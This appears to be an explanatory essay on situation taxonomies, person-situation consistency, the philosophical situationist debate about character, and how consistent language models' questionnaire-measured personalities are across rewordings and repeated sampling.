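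Terwiel, Rauthmann and Luhmann (2020), in *Using the situational characteristics of the DIAMONDS taxonomy to distinguish sports*, asked 7,835 athletes to rate the sport they played most. Sports are useful for studying agreement between raters because their rules make the situation similar for everyone who plays. On scales from 1 to 7, chess had the highest average for Intellect (6.64), auto racing for Negativity (6.37) and competitive video gaming for Adversity (4.38). Capoeira, a playful Brazilian martial art full of feints, came first for both Positivity and Deception.

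Athletes in the same sport still differed a good deal. On an index from 0 (total disagreement) to 1 (total agreement), average agreement on the 24 statements was between .47 and .60. Terwiel and colleagues also dropped 11 sports because the reliability of their averaged ratings fell below .75, but with many raters an average can easily meet that standard even when the athletes see their sport quite differently. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average over 57 athletes, about the typical number per sport, has a reliability of .75 even if any two athletes' ratings correlate only .05.

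Evidence on cues supports using the shorter questionnaires. *Measuring the Situational Eight DIAMONDS Characteristics of Situations* compared a 32-item version with a 24-item one by correlating both with cues from people's written descriptions of situations. Rauthmann and Sherman (2017) report in *S8* that the correlations were almost identical. A version with only one item per dimension is practical for surveys that interrupt people several times a day. Researchers who recorded cues with smartphones found that time and location were particularly informative about how people rated their situations, so nominal labels can carry psychological information.

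Halevy and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which people reported their situations and behavior during daily life. People acted less honestly in situations that involved more deception, even after the researchers accounted for how honest each person generally was. Extraverts acted more dominantly than others, and people acted less dominantly when adversity was high. Personality and the situation each improved the prediction of behavior.

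The choice of statements limits what factor analysis can find. If a set of statements barely mentions whether a situation is familiar or strange, no analysis of it will produce a dimension of familiarity. Halevy and colleagues note that the Riverside Situational Q-Sort was modeled on a personality questionnaire, which may be partly why several DIAMONDS dimensions resemble personality traits. Rauthmann and colleagues accept that the eight dimensions don't cover everything, but recommend them as a common language.

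### An exam, a chat and a job interview

Ratings on such dimensions can differ between situations in the same place and be similar across places. Suppose that several raters give these average scores, from 1 to 7, to an exam, a casual chat in the same classroom, and a job interview across town.

| | Exam | Chat | Job interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Intellect | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Adversity | 2 | 1 | 3 |
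| Mating | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Positivity | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Negativity | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Deception | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Sociality | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The distance between two situations is the square root of the sum of their squared differences,

$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{8}(x_k - y_k)^2}$$

where $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the two situations' ratings on dimension $k$. For the exam and the chat this gives

$$\sqrt{36+25+1+4+16+16+0+36} = \sqrt{134} \approx 11.6$$

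and for the exam and the interview

$$\sqrt{1+1+1+0+1+1+1+9} = \sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$$

The exam is three times as far from the chat as from the interview, even though the exam and the chat take place at the same desks. The distance between the chat and the interview is √77, or about 8.8, out of a maximum of about 17.

These distances allow a rough prediction about a situation in which nobody has yet observed the person. Suppose a student's anxiety is 6 out of 7 in exams and 2 in classroom chats. If we weight each known value by the inverse of its distance from the interview, the predicted anxiety in the interview is

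$$\frac{6/3.9 + 2/8.8}{1/3.9 + 1/8.8} \approx 4.8$$

If researchers record a situation only as "classroom," they average a person's behavior during an exam with their behavior during a chat, and the average gives them no way to predict the person's behavior in an interview.

The calculation assumes that a one-point difference matters equally on every dimension and for every person. It also depends on having the right dimensions, and researchers have proposed several competing sets.

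### Rival lists and the "replicable six"

The seven dimensions of CAPTION are Complexity, Adversity, Positive Valence, Typicality, Importance, humOr and Negative Valence. Halevy and colleagues explain that its developers assumed that everyday language records the features of situations that matter to people. They took thousands of adjectives from a collection of texts containing millions of words, narrowed them down using ratings by experts and laypeople, and looked for the underlying dimensions.

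SAAP (Situational Affordances for Adaptive Problems) starts from evolutionary theory instead and concerns problems that people's ancestors had to solve, such as avoiding disease, finding and keeping a mate, caring for relatives and gaining status. The Situation Five came from German adjectives. Oreg, Edwards and Rauthmann used Hebrew adjectives in *The Situation Six* (2020) and found six dimensions.

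Two taxonomies can use the same name for different dimensions. In DIAMONDS, Adversity means being threatened, criticized or dominated by someone. In CAPTION, it means that a situation is exhausting or stressful, which is closer to what DIAMONDS calls Negativity. A long solitary hike in bad weather could therefore score high on Adversity in CAPTION and low in DIAMONDS. CAPTION also has a dimension for how typical a situation is, which DIAMONDS lacks, while DIAMONDS has one for romance and sex.

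CAPTION's developers found that it predicted most of the outcomes they studied better than DIAMONDS did, including good and bad moods, self-esteem and intrinsic motivation. DIAMONDS did better only for people's sense of control. These outcomes are mostly feelings, so the comparison doesn't show which set of dimensions better predicts what people do.

*The description of situations* (2018) compared the two systems and identified five dimensions that appear in both. Scales that should match correlated between .47 and .69, and scales that should differ correlated between .18 and .30. Even the most closely matched pair of scales shares only about half of its variance.

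In *The Oxford Handbook of Psychological Situations*, Rauthmann, Horstmann and Sherman (2020) compared seven taxonomies and proposed that most of the dimensions fall into six groups, the "replicable six". The first five resemble the Big Five traits.

| Group | What it asks about a situation | Similar trait |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Does it pose a danger or obstacle? | Disagreeableness |
| Stress | Does it cause distress or frustration? | Neuroticism |
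| Tasks | Is there work to do? | Conscientiousness |
| Processing | Does it call for thought? | Openness (intellect) |
| Fun | Does it allow a good time? | Extraversion |
| Mundaneness | Is it routine? | None |

Researchers found similar dimensions by very different methods, which is encouraging, but the research teams overlapped. Rauthmann worked on both DIAMONDS and the Situation Six, Sherman on both DIAMONDS and SAAP, and Horstmann on the Situation Five. The bigger weakness is that nobody had given all seven questionnaires to the same people. The researchers matched some dimensions through their correlations with DIAMONDS, and others by their content or by inferring that if A correlates with B, and B with C, then A should correlate with C.

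That inference is risky when the correlations are moderate. The correlation between A and C can lie anywhere within

$$r_{AB}\,r_{BC} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}$$

If both known correlations are .6, the third can be anywhere from −.28 to 1. The six groups are therefore a sensible hypothesis, but their number could still change.

Tests of the eight DIAMONDS dimensions in other countries have had mixed results. In *Situational taxonomy of major dimensions in Estonia*, Leesmaa found that six dimensions described the ratings of 293 Estonian students better than eight did, but the eight-dimension model mostly fitted well among 431 South Korean adults. For now, researchers can reasonably use any of the broad systems if they say which one and don't assume that dimensions with the same name are interchangeable.

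### Separating contact from construal

A rating of a situation depends on both contact and construal. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, the psychologist Sophie Bauditz and colleagues compared DIAMONDS ratings from controlled online discussions with ratings from daily life to find out how much each matters.

In the laboratory study, German university students met on Zoom for about an hour a week in same-sex groups of three or four strangers. In the first three sessions they introduced themselves and talked about shared interests. In the last three they discussed moral dilemmas, which the researchers had chosen to create tension. Research assistants followed a fixed protocol and regularly interrupted the conversation with questionnaires. The article lists 189 participants in its summary and 186, after exclusions, in its methods section.

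Changing the topic had a small effect in the intended direction. On a six-point scale, average Positivity fell from 3.91 to 3.48 and average Adversity rose from 1.25 to 1.46, so even the contentious sessions were hardly threatening.

In the daily-life study, 1,596 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland answered five short surveys a day. They did this in up to five rounds, about five months apart, and produced 72,211 reports. They rated their personality at that moment and the situation, and reported whom they were with, where they were and what they were doing.

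The researchers estimated how a person's momentary behavior and feelings on each of the five traits changed when the person rated a situation higher than usual on each of the eight DIAMONDS dimensions. Because people were compared with their own averages, someone who rates every situation as pleasant doesn't affect the result. When people saw more Positivity, for example, they also described themselves as more extraverted and agreeable. The coefficients ran from .01 to .36 in the laboratory and from .01 to .21 in daily life, so a one-point difference in a rating went with a difference of at most about a third of a point on the seven-point personality scales.

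People also differed in how strongly their states and perceptions were connected. In the laboratory, a model with a separate slope for each person was best for 28 of the 40 combinations. The other 12 mostly involved Adversity, Mating and Deception, which hardly varied in a moderated video call. In daily life, where the researchers added a rating of how typical the situation was, separate slopes were best for all 45 combinations.

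The overall pattern was similar in both studies. The two sets of 40 standardized coefficients correlated .89, and their average size was almost the same (.095 in the laboratory and .089 in daily life). Bauditz and colleagues reason that if the pattern holds when everyone is in much the same situation, construal must be its main source. The exceptions were Duty and Mating, for which some connections reversed direction between the studies. This may be because the laboratory gave everyone the same assigned task and only same-sex company.

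The researchers tested 450 ways that cues in daily life (company, place or activity) might change a connection, and 158 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Company mattered most and activity least, and some connections changed direction.

| Connection | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived Duty and conscientious behavior | While relaxing | While working |
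| Perceived Duty and extraverted behavior | While socializing | While working |
| Perceived typicality and neurotic feelings | In private spaces | In public places and outdoors |

Bauditz and colleagues attribute the middle row to conflicting goals. Talking to people at work can help get a task done, but someone who notices a duty during a party has to choose between doing it and socializing. An average over work and parties could show no connection between duty and extraversion, even if the connection were dependable in each setting. They conclude that contact affects which connections appear and how strong they are, but they still regard construal as the main influence.

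The evidence that contact matters is stronger than the evidence that construal matters most, because contact was only roughly constant in the laboratory. If a group had an awkward evening, all its members might rate the session as less pleasant and describe themselves as less extraverted, and this real difference between sessions would look like construal. However, the pattern of connections was almost identical in friendly and contentious sessions (a correlation of .97), so the topic at least was not responsible. A stricter analysis would compare members of the same group in the same session.

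Another doubt is that some of the laboratory data in the main analysis may have come from situations that nobody had standardized. Before each session, participants rated the situation they had just been in, which could have been a lecture or a bus ride. The reported average of 16.6 assessments per person over six sessions must include these ratings, and the main analysis may have included them too.

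In daily life, participants chose many of their own situations and reported the cues themselves. Working from home might count as a private space to one participant and a professional setting to another. Bauditz and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate the kinds of situations people enter from how they interpret them. Even the reversals can be read in more than one way, because "something needs to be done" may mean a nagging chore to someone on the sofa and a welcome challenge to the same person at work. If so, place and activity affect behavior partly by changing how people interpret the cue.

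### Do the ratings only restate the rater's mood?

A person in a bad mood may rate a meeting as unpleasant and also report feeling tense. If researchers then find that Negativity predicts neurotic feelings, they may only have measured the same mood twice. Rauthmann and Sherman (2016) acknowledge in *Situation Change* that when the only rating comes from the person in the situation, the "situation variable" is essentially a variable about the person.

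There is evidence for the objection. Bauditz and colleagues cite research in which accounting for people's current feelings weakened or removed several connections between perceptions and states. Their own results are also consistent with it. The connections involving Positivity and Negativity changed least with company, place and activity. They attribute this to good and bad mattering in every situation, but a mood that affected both sets of ratings would produce the same stability.

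But mood can't explain why chess players rated their sport so high on Intellect, or why average Adversity rose when the discussion turned to moral dilemmas. *An Exploration of Subjective Situation Dimensions Associated With Situation-Specific Behavior* likewise reports that ratings on five situation dimensions changed when researchers experimentally altered the situation. So the ratings contain information about situations, and the practical problem is separating it from the rater's state.

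The usual remedy is to have other people rate the situations. Rauthmann and Sherman had participants wear small video cameras and had others rate the recordings, so the ratings did not depend on what participants chose to write down. Averaging the ratings of several people then cancels out most of the effect of their individual moods. If two raters' scores correlate at .3, the average of ten raters has a reliability of .81 by the Spearman-Brown formula.

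Outside ratings of situations solve only part of the problem. Bauditz and colleagues report that in an earlier study, people's own ratings predicted their states better than ratings by observers who were present. This could mean that how people interpret a situation matters more than which situation they encounter, but people's own ratings would also have an advantage if mood affected both those ratings and their reports of their states.

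Rauthmann and Sherman (2018), in *Toward a Research Agenda for the Study of Situation Perceptions*, propose dividing the variance in ratings into components. The arithmetic is the same as for Ann and Ben's sharp remarks, with ratings in place of behavior. Each situation's average rating reflects its shared meaning, and the interaction term combines individual construal with passing mood and error. Here too, only a second round of ratings on another day can separate construal from mood and error. If a person interprets the situation the same way again, that interpretation is part of how they see it, whereas a bad mood should usually have passed.

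A study of ambiguous pictures gives some reason to expect lasting differences. Bauditz and colleagues report that people who rated drawings from the Thematic Apperception Test, which can suggest many stories, agreed substantially, but those higher in neuroticism saw more threat and criticism in the same pictures. It is hard to attribute this entirely to one day's mood, though a single session can't rule that out. The objection therefore seems right about studies that relate people's own ratings of Positivity or Negativity to their own reported feelings. It has less force for ratings of Duty and Intellect, and little for ratings averaged over outsiders.

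### Can common dimensions describe one person's situations?

Factor analysis finds the qualities on which many situations differ for many raters, whereas Mischel and Shoda's theory concerns active features, which may matter to only one person. A child who gets angry only when someone mentions his glasses has an if-then profile, but no general questionnaire has a scale for remarks about glasses.

Common dimensions can capture some individual differences, because two people may respond in opposite ways to the same dimension. The woman who dislikes being ignored becomes less irritable as Sociality rises, while the man who dislikes personal stories becomes more irritable. One scale with a separate slope for each person can describe both. Bauditz and colleagues' data show separate slopes of this kind. In *Individual Differences in Contingencies Between Situation Characteristics and Personality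 States*, Kuper, Breil and colleagues also estimated such slopes from more than 32,000 daily-life reports.

The distances between situations can vary between people in the same way. If $w_k$ is how much dimension $k$ matters to a particular person, the distance becomes

$$d_w(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k (x_k - y_k)^2}$$

Suppose a student's nerves depend only on how much conversation a situation demands. Sociality then has a weight of 1 and every other dimension has a weight of 0. The interview is now 3 points from both the exam and the chat, so it no longer resembles the exam more closely. With the equal weights that suited an average student, the same ratings would wrongly place the interview closer to the exam for this student.

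No choice of weights will help if the list omits the feature the child is responding to. Two teasing incidents can have identical ratings on all eight dimensions even though one is about a child's glasses and the other about his swimming. Researchers can look for missing features by comparing situations with nearly the same ratings. If the child repeatedly gets angry in one and stays calm in the other, the description is missing a feature, and the staff who know him may be able to name it. They can then record remarks about his glasses alongside the common ratings, though the added feature may be useless for comparing him with other children.

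## When does redescribing situations reveal a disposition, and when does it only fit the data?

Researchers who regroup situations after they know how people behaved can make any inconsistent record look consistent. If a boy at camp was furious on Monday and calm on Tuesday, staff who look for a difference between the two days will nearly always find one. The difference may be what set him off, such as a remark about his glasses, or it may have nothing to do with his anger. Likewise, a researcher who finds no stable pattern can blame the choice of features and try others.

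Suppose someone flips a fair coin once in each of twelve places. It lands heads in the kitchen, library, chapel, garden, café and bedroom, and tails on the bus and in the office, gym, shop, station and playground. The person then says that the coin lands heads in restful places and tails in busy ones. This rule fits all twelve flips, but the person labeled the places after seeing the results. Kitchens and cafés, for example, could also have been called busy.

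In a second round of flips in the same places, the rule will be right about six times out of twelve, which is no better than guessing. If the person had written the rule down before the first round, the chance of a perfect fit would have been 1 in 4,096. Because the person made up the rule afterward, a perfect fit was guaranteed, so it is no evidence about the coin.

The same thing can happen less obviously when a researcher searches a fixed list of features. Suppose each feature divides the twelve places into two groups at random. The chance that a given feature matches at least ten of the flips, in one direction or the other, is

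$$2 \times \frac{66 + 12 + 1}{4096} \approx .039$$

With 20 unrelated features to choose from, the chance that at least one of them fits the data this well is about 54 percent. With 89, the number of statements in the Riverside Situational Q-Sort, it is about 97 percent. The Q-Sort's statements overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but someone who searches the whole list and reports only the best match will often find a pattern in random data.

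Redescribing situations can also be circular. Mischel describes behavior as stable within a "functional equivalence class", a group of situations that have similar meanings for the person. If a researcher decides that two situations are equivalent because someone behaves the same way in both, people behave consistently across equivalent situations by definition. The Carleton study of conscientiousness avoided this circularity because other undergraduates had chosen the situations in advance.

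### The situationist dispute about character

Philosophers have argued about redescription while debating whether people have virtues such as courage and compassion. In the Aristotelian tradition, a virtue is a lasting state of character that a good person shows even when circumstances make it hard. "Situationists" hold that psychological evidence counts against most people having such traits.

*Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris 1998) begins with an experiment that Alice Isen and Paula Levin published in 1972. As people left a phone booth, a woman working with the researchers dropped a folder of papers in their path. Fourteen of the 16 people who had just found a dime in the coin return slot helped her, compared with one of the 25 who had found nothing. Doris concludes from this and similar research that "people typically lack character". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia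 of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), Gilbert Harman went further in 1999 and wrote that there may be "no such thing as character".

Doris accepts that people differ in lasting ways, but he attributes this to "local traits", which are stable over time but tied to particular situations. Someone might reliably help with dropped papers after finding a dime in a payphone's coin slot and reliably refuse when the slot is empty. Doris calls such a person "dime-finding, dropped-paper compassionate". In his view, a personality consists of many local traits that need not agree morally, so one person may be disposed to honesty in some situations and to dishonesty in others.

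However, the phone booth data don't show that anyone has this local trait, because Isen and Levin compared two groups and observed each caller only once. They found a large difference in average helping between the two situations. They would have found the same difference if people had no lasting differences and nearly everyone helped after finding a dime. The figures are also uncertain, since Webber (2006) notes in *Virtue, Character and Situation* that repetitions of the experiment have produced wildly different results.

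Studies that observe the same people more than once provide better support for local traits. Webber notes that in Hartshorne and May's data, children who cheated on one exam were likely to cheat on the next. Doris also cites research showing that people overestimate such consistency. In one study, people estimated a probability of about .8 that the more honest of two individuals in one situation would also be the more honest in the next. The correlation in the relevant behavioral data was .23, which implies a probability below .6.

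### Whose description of the situation counts?

In *Errors about errors* (2002), the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan accepts the data for the sake of argument but disputes what they show about character. He argues that the experiments don't account for how participants construed the situation, that some of the behaviors are only marginally relevant to the trait, and that the experiments leave out the trait's normative side. Whether someone picks up a stranger's papers may indeed tell us little about compassion, and a person who keeps a trivial promise late hasn't clearly been dishonest.

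Rachana Kamtekar made a related objection in 2004. *Lack of character?* (2013) quotes her complaint that situationists treat a trait as an "isolable and nonrational disposition" to produce some stereotyped behavior. In the traditional view, she argues, a virtue involves judgment and feeling as well as action, and people should be consistent by their own values and goals. Behavior that looks inconsistent to an observer may then make sense to the person.

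In an experiment at Princeton Theological Seminary, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent students to another building to give a talk. On the way, the students passed someone slumped in a doorway who seemed to need help. Among those who believed they were early, 63 percent stopped, compared with 45 percent of those on time and 10 percent of those in a hurry. Darley and Batson reported that some of the hurried students had not seen the situation as one that called for an ethical decision. If a student didn't see that anyone needed help, it would be wrong to record that student as having refused to help.

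The construal explanation makes the students' behavior easier to understand, but it doesn't rescue the virtue of compassion. Doris replies that a compassionate person is supposed to notice when others need help. If running late is enough to stop people from noticing, the inconsistency is in their moral perception, which also depends heavily on the situation.

The appeal to people's own standards also needs limits, or it could be used to explain away any result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply in which participants in these experiments had compassion, but another virtue outweighed it. People who gave apparently dangerous electric shocks at an experimenter's request may have been acting on obedience, and people who ignored a woman's cries because a stranger in the room ignored them may have been acting on trust. If the list of virtues is long enough, almost any action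 will express one. In *Character and Consistency*, Doris objects similarly to Allport's remark that even habits contrary to a trait don't disprove it. It is hard to see what would count against the trait if contrary habits don't.

Vices can play the same role. Kleingeld (2015), in *Consistent egoists and situation managers*, raises the consistent egoist as a problem for situationism. Someone who helps only when helping is easy or pleasant will look inconsistent in compassion but consistent in self-interest. This could be a real discovery about the person, or it could repeat the coin example if we wait to see whether the person helps before deciding whether helping was in their interest.

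Webber proposes that a trait is a disposition to be inclined, with a certain strength, toward a certain kind of behavior, so a person can have an inclination but act on a stronger one. This fits Stanley Milgram's experiments, the source of the electric shock example, in which about 65 percent of participants continued to the highest voltage even though many showed severe emotional strain. Webber suggests that the participants were deferring to someone who seemed to know what was appropriate. In Milgram's variations, only 20 percent continued to the end when someone who appeared to be another volunteer took the experimenter's place, and everyone stopped almost immediately when two experimenters disagreed about whether to go on. Deference is more than a redescription of the original result, because the outcome changed with the apparent expertise and agreement of the people giving orders.

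### Can CAPS supply the missing virtues?

Nancy Snow (2010) and Daniel Russell (2009) used CAPS to defend an Aristotelian view of character. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers can identify a character trait with a cluster of the beliefs, feelings and goals in the CAPS model. For example, when someone who fears rats sees one, this activates the fear, beliefs about disease and a desire to avoid the rat, whether it is in a bedroom, at an office or by a pool.

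A virtue could work in the same way. A generous woman might notice that someone lacks something she can spare, care that they lack it, and offer to help. She might do this at work, at a family dinner and on a train, but not in the many situations where nobody needs anything. An observer who recorded only places might call her inconsistent, although she responds to the same psychological feature each time.

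The reply is that CAPS allows for such a person but gives no reason to think many people are like her. The model is equally compatible with narrow traits, vices, and traits that are partly good and partly bad. So Harman and Doris could accept much of CAPS and still hold that most people lack the traditional virtues.

A club treasurer might account for every penny of his friends' money but inflate his expenses whenever a large company is paying. His if-then profile may be perfectly stable, and his friends may be right to trust him with their money, but few people would call him honest. The profile may not express a single trait. Loyalty to friends could explain both behaviors, or he may have a scruple about cheating friends and an unrelated resentment of large companies. High stability in his profile would show that the pattern lasts, but not whether it has one source or two, or whether it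 is admirable.

### Five tests for a claimed disposition

We can leave the question of whether a disposition is a virtue until there is good evidence that the person has it. Each test below rules out a way that a false claim about a disposition could pass the earlier tests. The tests apply to claims about a child at a camp and to claims about a language model answering prompts.

Fixing the list of features before anyone sees the behavior prevents researchers from sorting situations to fit the results. The same precaution applies when observers record whether a situation has a feature. An observer who has just seen a boy hit another child may be more willing to classify the remark before the blow as teasing, so ideally someone who doesn't know what happened next should classify it. Researchers may still discover a feature by looking through old data, but they then need new data to test it.

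If a profile reveals a disposition, it should recur on new occasions. Even with fixed features, one set of observations will contain accidental highs and lows. The rule about restful and busy places fails this test because its success rate falls to about half on the next twelve flips.

**Does it hold in new nominal settings?** If a child fights on the playground every week, "playground" would pass the first two tests as the feature, although the real cause might be one bully who plays there. If teasing provokes the child, the child should also fight when teased at a swimming dock where nobody has observed them before.

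Research on helping provides an example at the level of groups. Redescribing "found a dime" as "was in a good mood" yields the prediction that people will also help more when something else has cheered them up. Webber reports that people were more willing to answer survey questions in sunny weather, and more willing to help with a task after receiving a cookie. The cookie did not make them more willing to hinder someone, so it hadn't just made them more agreeable to any request. These results support the redescription much better than the original phone booth experiment could, though Webber points out that all these experiments involved trivial kinds of help.

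**Does it predict better than a broad-trait model, and better than shuffled labels?** To compare it with a broad trait, suppose that researchers know each child's average level of aggression exactly. They want to predict how far the child will be above or below that average in each situation during the second half of the summer. With $i$ and $e$ again standing for interaction and noise, and $s = i/(i+e)$ for profile stability, the average squared errors of three ways of predicting are

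$$\text{average only: } i + e$$
$$\text{first-half profile, taken literally: } 2e$$
$$\text{first-half profile, with its deviations multiplied by } s\text{: } (i+e)(1 - s^2)$$

At the summer camp, $s$ was .47 for verbal aggression. Predicting from the literal profile would then give an error 6 percent larger than predicting from the average alone, because the profile includes the first half's noise as if it were characteristic of the child. Multiplying the deviations by .47 would make the error 22 percent smaller than with the average. So a profile can contain real information and still make predictions worse if a researcher uses its deviations at full size.

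Shuffling the situation labels shows how strongly two profiles would correlate by chance. The two profiles of Cara, the invented camper, correlated .83. Her second set of scores can be assigned to the five situations in 120 ways, and 4 of them give a correlation at least this high, so the probability of doing this well by chance is about 1 in 30. With only three situations there are six possible orders, so even a perfect match could happen by chance at least one time in six. A convincing result therefore needs many people, many situations, or repeated samples.

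One test of a disposition is whether behavior shifts when the psychological feature changes and the setting does not. Adults may give most of their warnings when a group is already noisy, so a child who is upset by noise would appear to react to warnings, even on new occasions and in new places. To separate the two, researchers have to change the warning and keep the noise the same. Milgram's variations did this for a whole group by changing the person who gave the orders while keeping the same room and shock machine. To test an individual disposition, researchers must also show that the change affects some people more than others, in the way they predicted. Downey and Feldman's experiment on rejection sensitivity was designed to test this by giving students of known sensitivity different reasons for the same canceled conversation.

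### Which tests did the camp study meet?

| Test | Camp study |
|---|---|
| Features fixed in advance | Met |
| Recurs on fresh occasions | Met, most clearly for verbal aggression and compliance |
| Holds in new nominal settings | Not tested directly |
| Beats a broad trait and shuffled labels | Met against a simple broad trait and shuffled labels |
| Behavior shifts when only the feature changes | Not tested |

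The study handled the problem of regrouping well because Mischel and Shoda used the same five situations for every child. Nobody could make an unstable profile look stable by grouping situations differently for that child. The features came from descriptions by people who had already watched children at the camp, but this is a legitimate source of hypotheses as long as other observations test them.

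The third test is possible because the researchers chose situations that occurred in many places, but Mischel and Shoda's account doesn't include the necessary comparison. For example, the test could compare a child's profile from woodworking and meals with the same child's profile from the playground and the cabin. If both samples came from a similar mix of places, habits tied to those places could have contributed to the correlation. Mischel and Shoda say only that information about psychological features "might be used" to predict behavior in other contexts with those features.

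In the fourth test, the correlation averaged over every possible shuffling of the labels is exactly zero, which is also what a simple broad-trait model predicts. The mean correlations at the camp were clearly higher, but they don't rule out a trait whose effects differ across situations.

The evidence falls furthest short on the last test. The observers recorded teasing and warnings as they happened, and children partly brought these on themselves. A child who is often aggressive toward adults will probably receive more warnings, and sharper ones. "An adult warns the child" may therefore be a harsher event for that child than for others, and some of what looks like a difference in how children react may be a difference in the warnings they receive. An experimenter could remove this doubt by giving every child the same warning, but it would be hard to justify provoking children who were in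 treatment for aggression.

### How narrow can a condition be?

Once traits can be defined by narrow conditions, it is hard to say how narrow those conditions may be. Webber illustrates Doris's position with traits such as "sailing-in-rough-weather-with-friends-courage", which a person could have while being a coward in the same weather with new acquaintances. A review of *Lack of Character* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Doris gives no satisfactory account of what counts as a "situation". Without one, a critic of broad traits can keep dividing situations until every trait looks local, and a defender of stable personality can use the same method to make every person look consistent.

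If the conditions are made specific enough, each describes only one occasion. "On the afternoon of July 9, after losing at chess to his cousin, he slammed the door" is a fact about the past, and rewriting it as a disposition to slam doors in exactly those circumstances adds nothing. Doris mentions the old joke about the doctor who explains that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist John Johnson similarly complained in 1999 that CAPS mostly gave new labels to desires, beliefs and abilities that common sense already recognized.

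The data become too sparse well before that limit. Suppose observers record 320 encounters for one child and describe each by a set of yes-or-no features. Two features give four kinds of situation, with about 80 encounters in each. Six features give 64 kinds, with about five encounters in each. The standard error of a rate near one half then grows from about .06 to .22. Nine features give 512 kinds, more than the number of encounters, so most of the profile would be blank and the rest would mostly restate what the child did in single encounters.

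Whether one more division is worthwhile depends on how much the behavior differs and how many cases there are. Suppose a boy reacts aggressively to teasing about his glasses at one rate and to teasing about his swimming at another, and observers have recorded $n$ incidents of each. Let $\delta$ be half the difference between the two true rates, and $v$ the average of rate × (1 − rate). If the observers estimate the rates separately, the expected squared error of each is about $v/n$. If they use one combined rate, it is $v/2n + \delta^2$. Separate rates are therefore better when

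$$n > \frac{v}{2\delta^2}$$

With true rates of .8 and .2, one incident of each kind is enough for the distinction to improve predictions. With rates of .55 and .45, the observers would need about 50 of each. Both distinctions could be real, but in an ordinary summer only the larger one would help.

A condition can also be specific and still apply in many settings. People can remark on a boy's glasses at lunch, at school or at a cousin's wedding, and a claim about how he responds can fail in any of those places. By contrast, "finding a dime in a mall phone booth and then meeting a woman who drops papers" mostly lists the details of one setting. If a phone booth at an airport counts as a different condition, what someone does there can't count for or against the claim.

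We also have more reason to accept a narrow disposition when an explanation for it predicts something new. If the boy is angry about remarks on his glasses because he is ashamed of his appearance, he should also react to jokes about his haircut. If he is angry because a certain group of boys used to break his glasses, he should react less to those jokes and more to someone reaching for his face. Both explanations fit the incidents staff have already seen, so only new incidents could show which is right.

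## How inconsistent are language models across situations?

Consistency should be easier to study in language models than in people, because a researcher can put a model in the same situation a thousand times, then change one word and repeat the test. Camp staff who want to know why a boy gets angry must wait for someone to make another remark about his glasses. But the usual measures of consistency assume an individual who lasts over time and belongs to a population, and it isn't obvious what would count as such an individual, or as its population, for a language model.

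### What counts as an individual, a retest and a comparison group?

A researcher might treat the trained network as the individual, or a persona that a prompt asks it to adopt, or a single conversation.

| Individual | Second occasion | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | A new conversation | Other networks |
| Persona | A new conversation with the same persona prompt | Other personas |
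| One conversation | A later point in it | Other conversations |

Whether a language model seems consistent can depend on whether we treat the network or each persona it plays as the individual. Suppose a network plays a shy librarian and a loud salesman, each the same way every time. If we treat the network as the individual, it is very inconsistent in sociability, even though each persona is consistent.

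Most studies retest a language model by sampling its answers repeatedly. The model calculates a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely words, and at a temperature of zero the answers hardly vary.

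A person who retakes a questionnaire after two weeks has had new experiences and may remember the earlier answers, but neither is usually true of a model that starts a new conversation. Repeated sampling therefore measures how much a model's answers vary by chance, which the researcher partly controls through the temperature. It gives little evidence of whether a tendency lasts. To study that, a researcher could follow a model through a long conversation or compare successive versions of it.

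Measuring cross-situational consistency also requires a group of models to rank, and most studies include only a few. With five models, the rank correlation between two situations has a standard deviation of .5 even when the two rankings are unrelated. Some of the models are also closely related, such as a small and a large version from the same company.

Most researchers therefore compare a model with itself and check whether its average answer changes when the prompt changes. This tests absolute consistency, and people would fail that test too. A model whose answers change between situations may still have broad traits if other models' answers change in a similar way.

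### Rewording a questionnaire

Rewording a question is one of the mildest changes a researcher can make. In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reworded Chinese versions of two questionnaires: the BFI-2, which measures the five broad traits, and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people into types. They wrote three new versions of the BFI-2 and two of the MBTI. Sixty people completed all seven questionnaires twice, two weeks apart. GPT-4o, DeepSeek, and the much smaller ChatGLM3-6B and Llama 3.1-8B each completed every questionnaire 100 times.

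The people's scores were steady, with correlations of .72 to .93 over the two weeks and agreement of .88 to .94 between wordings. The models' averages depended more visibly on the wording. On a scale from 12 to 60, GPT-4o's average conscientiousness was 55.1 with the original wording and 52.4, 57.4 and 48.7 with the three others. Its standard deviation across runs was never above 2.4, so chance can't explain the gap of almost nine points between the highest and lowest averages. Wang and colleagues conclude that models' personalities are much less stable than people's.

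Their figures don't support that conclusion for retests, because they used a correlation for people and a variance for models. To compare the two, we need the variance of one person's score between occasions, which is

$$\text{error variance} = (1 - r) \times \text{variance among people}$$

The people's retest correlation for conscientiousness was .84. If we assume their scores had a standard deviation of 7 points, the error variance would be (1 − .84) × 49, or about 8. GPT-4o's variance across runs was 1.4, and Llama's was 8.9. By this estimate, GPT-4o was steadier than a typical person, and Llama was about as steady.

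The evidence on wording is better, but it also depends on the measure. The human figures describe how well people kept their positions relative to one another, and we can calculate the same for the models. Across the four models, average conscientiousness with the original wording correlates .90, .89 and .78 with the averages from the three reworded versions, compared with .92 for people. Four models are far too few for a dependable correlation, and the gap between the two large models and the two small ones produces most of it. Still, the large models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek, had higher self-reported conscientiousness scores than the small ones in every version.

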